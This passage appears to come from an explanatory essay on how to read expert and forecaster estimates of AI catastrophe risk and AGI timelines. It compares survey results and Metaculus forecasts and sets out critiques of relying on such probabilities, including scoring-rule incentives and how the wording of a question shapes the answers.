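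The superforecasters make a slightly better comparison because they are chosen for their forecasting record, not their interest in AI. If the tournament's 2.13% is spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, about 0.8 percentage points fall before 2050. The recent superforecaster median that Robins used in his calculation was 0.88% for a catastrophe of the same size by 2050. The two figures are nearly the same, but the tournament's superforecasters may not have expected the risk to be spread evenly, and the two groups again had different members.

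High numbers from new surveys can be just as misleading as low ones. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Those estimates aren't comparable with the tournament's 3%, which the article also mentions, because the tournament's figure was for human extinction, while the new study counted a loss of $100 billion or severe damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which used a much higher threshold, put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%.

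### Did everyone's timeline get shorter?

Many forecasters brought their dates forward after late 2024, but that doesn't mean experts in general did. AI Impacts' series ends in December 2024, so it doesn't cover this period. Its date moved by five years in that last round and by 13 in the round before, so the largest recorded shift among ordinary researchers came before reasoning models.

In the first survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel, the median expert expected AI's effect on society by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. That would be a large effect, but much smaller than the one *AI 2027* describes. The eighth survey, in spring 2026, defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical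 occupation, and asked when it would arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median arrival date of 2050. A single person who held both beliefs would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%.

The panel's answers also need careful reading because some questions ask members to predict how the panel itself will vote. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel, quotes a correction the institute made after criticism. According to the correction, the average expert thought that 23% of panelists would say, in 2030, that events most resembled the rapid scenario. That would be the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress if experts expected the vote to be unanimous one way or the other. But if they all expected an ambiguous world in which about a quarter of the panel votes for "rapid", they would give the same 23%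 while seeing almost no chance that the rapid scenario wins the vote.

On Metaculus, the expected date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028. The question requires one system to pass a form of Turing test, do well on tests of language and school mathematics, and learn to play an old Atari game. Today's models could probably pass several of these tests easily, and some of the delay may reflect doubts about whether anyone will run the rest. Still, someone who followed only this forecast would have seen timelines lengthen during a year of rapid progress, as Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's did in 2025. Metaculus users also forecast whether humanity will go extinct by 2100, but that question counts every cause, so a change in the forecast wouldn't show what they thought about AI.

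Another round of AI Impacts' survey would probably produce earlier dates. In October 2023 researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. In 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts put the probability of this happening by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mowshowitz reported came in 2026. An error this large about one milestone is a good reason for experts to revise their other dates, though not necessarily their risk estimates.

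### Does a change mean anything if the number doesn't?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind Normal Tech, think that nobody should base policy on any of these probabilities. They consider three ways to justify one. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do to estimate the risk of a house fire, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do to calculate the risk of an asteroid impact, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is to rely on the judgement of people with good forecasting records, but success in forecasting elections, wars and economic data is little evidence of how well someone can judge an event with no precedent.

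Even a long record wouldn't show whether somebody exaggerates small risks. Forecasting competitions often score people by the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. If an event has a true probability of 0.1% and a forecaster always says 1%, the error worsens their score by an average of 0.009², or about 0.00008 points per question. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% worsens it by 0.01 points, more than 100 times as much, so a forecaster could overstate every small risk tenfold and still win.

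The surveys also suggest that estimates depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 researchers gave extinction or disempowerment an average probability of 16.2%, but gave only 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes assuming high-level machine intelligence exists, even though the second category should include nearly everything in the first. The main difference is that the second question made them divide 100% among five possibilities. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a related complaint, that asking researchers for the probability of extinction encourages the idea that AI threatens it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a different study, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to say in their own words what worried them most. Only 3% named the existential threat. This suggests that few researchers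 think about extinction until somebody asks, though a person can consistently give it a 10% chance and worry more about fraud.

These are strong reasons not to treat 5% or 10% as a measurement of the danger. But even if researchers exaggerate the risk tenfold every time, a rise in their answers to the same question means that they have become more worried.

The reply works only if the error stayed the same, and it may have changed after 2023. By December 2024, newspapers had printed Hinton's 10–20% estimate many times. A researcher with no firm opinion, who would once have written 5% because it sounded suitably small, could now write 10% because it sounded like what sensible people say. If three in every hundred respondents did that, the median could have doubled.
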